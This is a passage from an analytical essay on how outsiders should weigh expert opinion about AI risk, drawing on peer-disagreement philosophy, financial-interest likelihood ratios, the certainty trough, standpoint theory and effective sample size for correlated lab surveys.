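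Cohen had such evidence. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, yet their students reached opposite conclusions, so at least one group had gone wrong. Suppose that group A is right about questions of this kind with probability *a*, that group B is right with probability *b*, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, then:

P(A is right) = a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

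When *a* and *b* are equal, the probability that A is right in a disagreement is 50%, whether both groups are usually right or usually wrong. If A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, it is 73%. Cohen could therefore have kept some of his confidence if he had independent reason to rate Oxford higher. Vavova gives an imagined example of such a reason, in which Quine was so charismatic that students followed him blindly, while A. J. Ayer, his Oxford counterpart, was a bore.

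Some philosophers think that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as scientists may about what killed the dinosaurs. The two sides in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk seem to be an example, since they reasoned from different historical starting points. Vavova answers that even then, people can break their own standards. For example, a researcher who values consistency might discover that wishful thinking had led her to hold inconsistent beliefs.

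Many real cases will be less clear than the priming experiment. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", where a suspicious origin is a reason for concern but does not justify giving up the belief. A researcher in that position could keep her estimate and ask people outside her circle to look for mistakes in it.

### Lab evidence, money and training

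An influence on experts adds information for an outsider only if it makes them more likely to hold a view when that view is true than when it is false.

Access to unreleased models gives lab staff better evidence on some questions. A researcher who has watched a new model run experiments unaided has good evidence about how soon AI could automate research. The same experience is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone, which depends on many further steps. It therefore makes sense to give lab staff's views more weight on timelines than on extinction risk. Outsiders also can't inspect private evidence, so they have to allow for the chance that it is less impressive than it sounds.

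A financial interest makes someone's view less credible, because the value of their shares has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it doesn't make everything they say worthless. Suppose disinterested researchers would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. A warning from one of them is then four times as likely if the danger is real, and a reassurance is four times as likely if it is not. Now suppose half of a company's researchers always say AI is safe, to protect their shares, while the other half answer as disinterested researchers would. A warning from one of the company's researchers is still four times as likely if the danger is real, but a reassurance is only 1.5 times as likely if it is not.

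| What a company researcher says | If AI is dangerous | If AI is not dangerous | How strongly it favours its own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is dangerous" | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| "It is safe" | 60% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 |

A warning from this company is as informative as one from a disinterested researcher, but a reassurance is much less so. If money instead led half of the staff to exaggerate the danger, reassurances would be fully informative and warnings would lose most of their value. If a quarter of the staff always warned and a quarter always reassured, either statement would shift the odds by about 1.9 to 1. Uncertainty about the direction of the bias is therefore a reason to discount both kinds of statement, but not to ignore them.

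Training in a subfield is the closest to Cohen's case, because it provides real knowledge along with persuasive teachers and like-minded friends. It also determines what evidence people collect. Someone whose job is to try to make models deceive their testers will see a lot of deception. Those cases show that deception can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. A researcher who only measures performance on standard tasks may see too little deception to judge the risk well.

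Applying Vavova's rule means comparing the two kinds of training without relying on arguments about AI risk. One way is to compare forecasting records. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-range questions. If nothing else were known about their judgement, each group should move towards the other's view. The AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The plain average is about 1.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.1%. But accuracy over three years is a weak guide to accuracy over eighty, so neither group has to move that far on this evidence alone.

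### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied nuclear missile guidance, argued that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people one step removed from producing knowledge about it, who rely on the results. The trough in the title is this low point in uncertainty. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain because they know how messy the work is, and people further away or opposed to the technology are also uncertain.

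If AI follows this pattern, a confident executive or investor deserves less trust than a hesitant engineer, although hesitation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to tell producers from users. An engineer who trains one part of a language model and uses the finished product all day would be just as hard to classify.

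O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the University College London survey that "distance lends enchantment" in AI and that the researchers closest to it are more uncertain. Their published results do not support this. The results show a wide range of worries, but a group can hold very different opinions without any of its members being uncertain. For example, half could be sure of disaster and half sure of safety.

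The comparisons with the British public don't help either. When asked about the data companies use to train models, 5% of researchers and 25% of the public answered "don't know". This fits the far side of the trough, but comparing the two ends can't show whether there is a dip between them. The public also seems less positive about AI than the researchers. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey. In that survey, 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of researchers.

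The survey data could provide a rough test for the trough among researchers. Asked how far their jobs involve AI, 75% of respondents said "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 4.7% "slightly". A quarter of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. If the trough exists, that share should be higher in the "mostly" group than in the "somewhat" group. A better survey would ask everyone for a range of probabilities as well as a single figure, and would include managers, investors and policymakers.

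### Do marginalised researchers notice different harms?

Background can also help people see things that others miss. This is the core of standpoint theory, an idea from feminist scholarship that O'Donovan and colleagues drew on for their survey. For example, a hiring system might mark down applicants who took a career break to raise children. Women are more likely to have taken such a break, to hear from friends who were rejected, and to wonder whether the software was responsible. A team of men with unbroken careers could test the system for months without thinking to check for this problem.

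On this view, discounting women's concern about bias because they are women would ignore evidence. Under Vavova's definition, the same influence can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. For example, experience of unfair hiring is relevant to whether hiring systems discriminate but has no obvious bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction.

The main objection is that having different priorities doesn't show that someone sees more accurately. In the UCL survey, the share of women who named bias as their main worry was twice that of men, but women may have more to lose from it. People with more to lose from a danger might spot it sooner or overestimate it, and the survey can't show which, because it measured what worried people and not how common any harm is. Shareholders and lab staff could also claim that their position lets them see what others miss.

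A defender of standpoint theory can accept most of this. Standpoint is more useful for finding a harm than for measuring it. Once someone has suggested that a hiring system penalises career breaks, for example, anyone can audit the system. The theory would gain support if marginalised researchers were first to report an unusually large share of the harms that later audits confirmed. A team choosing which risks to investigate therefore has a good reason to include people from many backgrounds, even if their estimates of the probability of disaster deserve no extra weight.

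### When 1,000 opinions count as 168

Shared background can make a large group of experts less informative than its size suggests. If colleagues at a lab pick up the same mistake, asking more of them won't cancel it out. The usual correction is the effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*n* is the number of people, *m* is the number in each lab, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two people at the same lab, a version of the intraclass correlation. To see where the formula comes from, suppose each person's error has variance *v*. The variance of a lab's total error is the sum of *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρ*v*. The sum is *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), compared with *mv* if the errors were independent.

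For 1,000 respondents from ten labs of 100 people, with ρ = 0.05:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 1,000 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 168

Even a small correlation between colleagues' views removes more than four fifths of the information. Surveying more people at the same ten labs hardly helps. With 1,000 people from each lab, the 10,000 responses would be worth only 196 independent opinions, and adding more respondents could never raise that figure above 200. Surveying more labs would help far more, but there are few other frontier labs to add.

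The result depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI labs. If ρ were 0.01, the 1,000 respondents would count as about 503 independent ones, and if it were 0.20, as about 48. Gordon and Dahl found an extra correlation of 0.008 between economists at the same university, which would give about 558. Labs may be more uniform than economics departments, since their staff share a mission and secret information as well as a workplace.

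The same reasoning applies to the July 2026 statement, but because its groups differ in size, *m* becomes an average that gives large groups more weight. With ρ = 0.05, the 1,134 names in the first count would be equivalent to only about 57 independent opinions, largely because so many came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

This discount matters when someone treats each answer as a separate measurement of how dangerous AI is. It doesn't apply when the survey is used to find out what lab staff think. If the ten labs are the only ones that exist, a poll of 1,000 staff is an excellent measure of that. The formula also assumes that errors at different labs are independent. If all 1,000 people had read the same misleading papers, and every pair's errors had a correlation of 0.05, their answers would be equivalent to only about 20 independent opinions.

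The formula's most important assumption is that people at a lab agree because they share an *error*. They may instead share good evidence. Suppose that staff at nine labs give an average P(doom) of 5%, and that the 100 staff at the tenth give 20% because they have all seen an alarming and well-designed test. Their 100 opinions should count as one piece of evidence, because they all rest on the same test. But that evidence should get its full weight rather than be discounted as groupthink, since the test might be more informative than everything the other nine labs know.

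An outsider who sees only the ten averages can't tell which explanation is correct unless the tenth lab shows the test to qualified people elsewhere.
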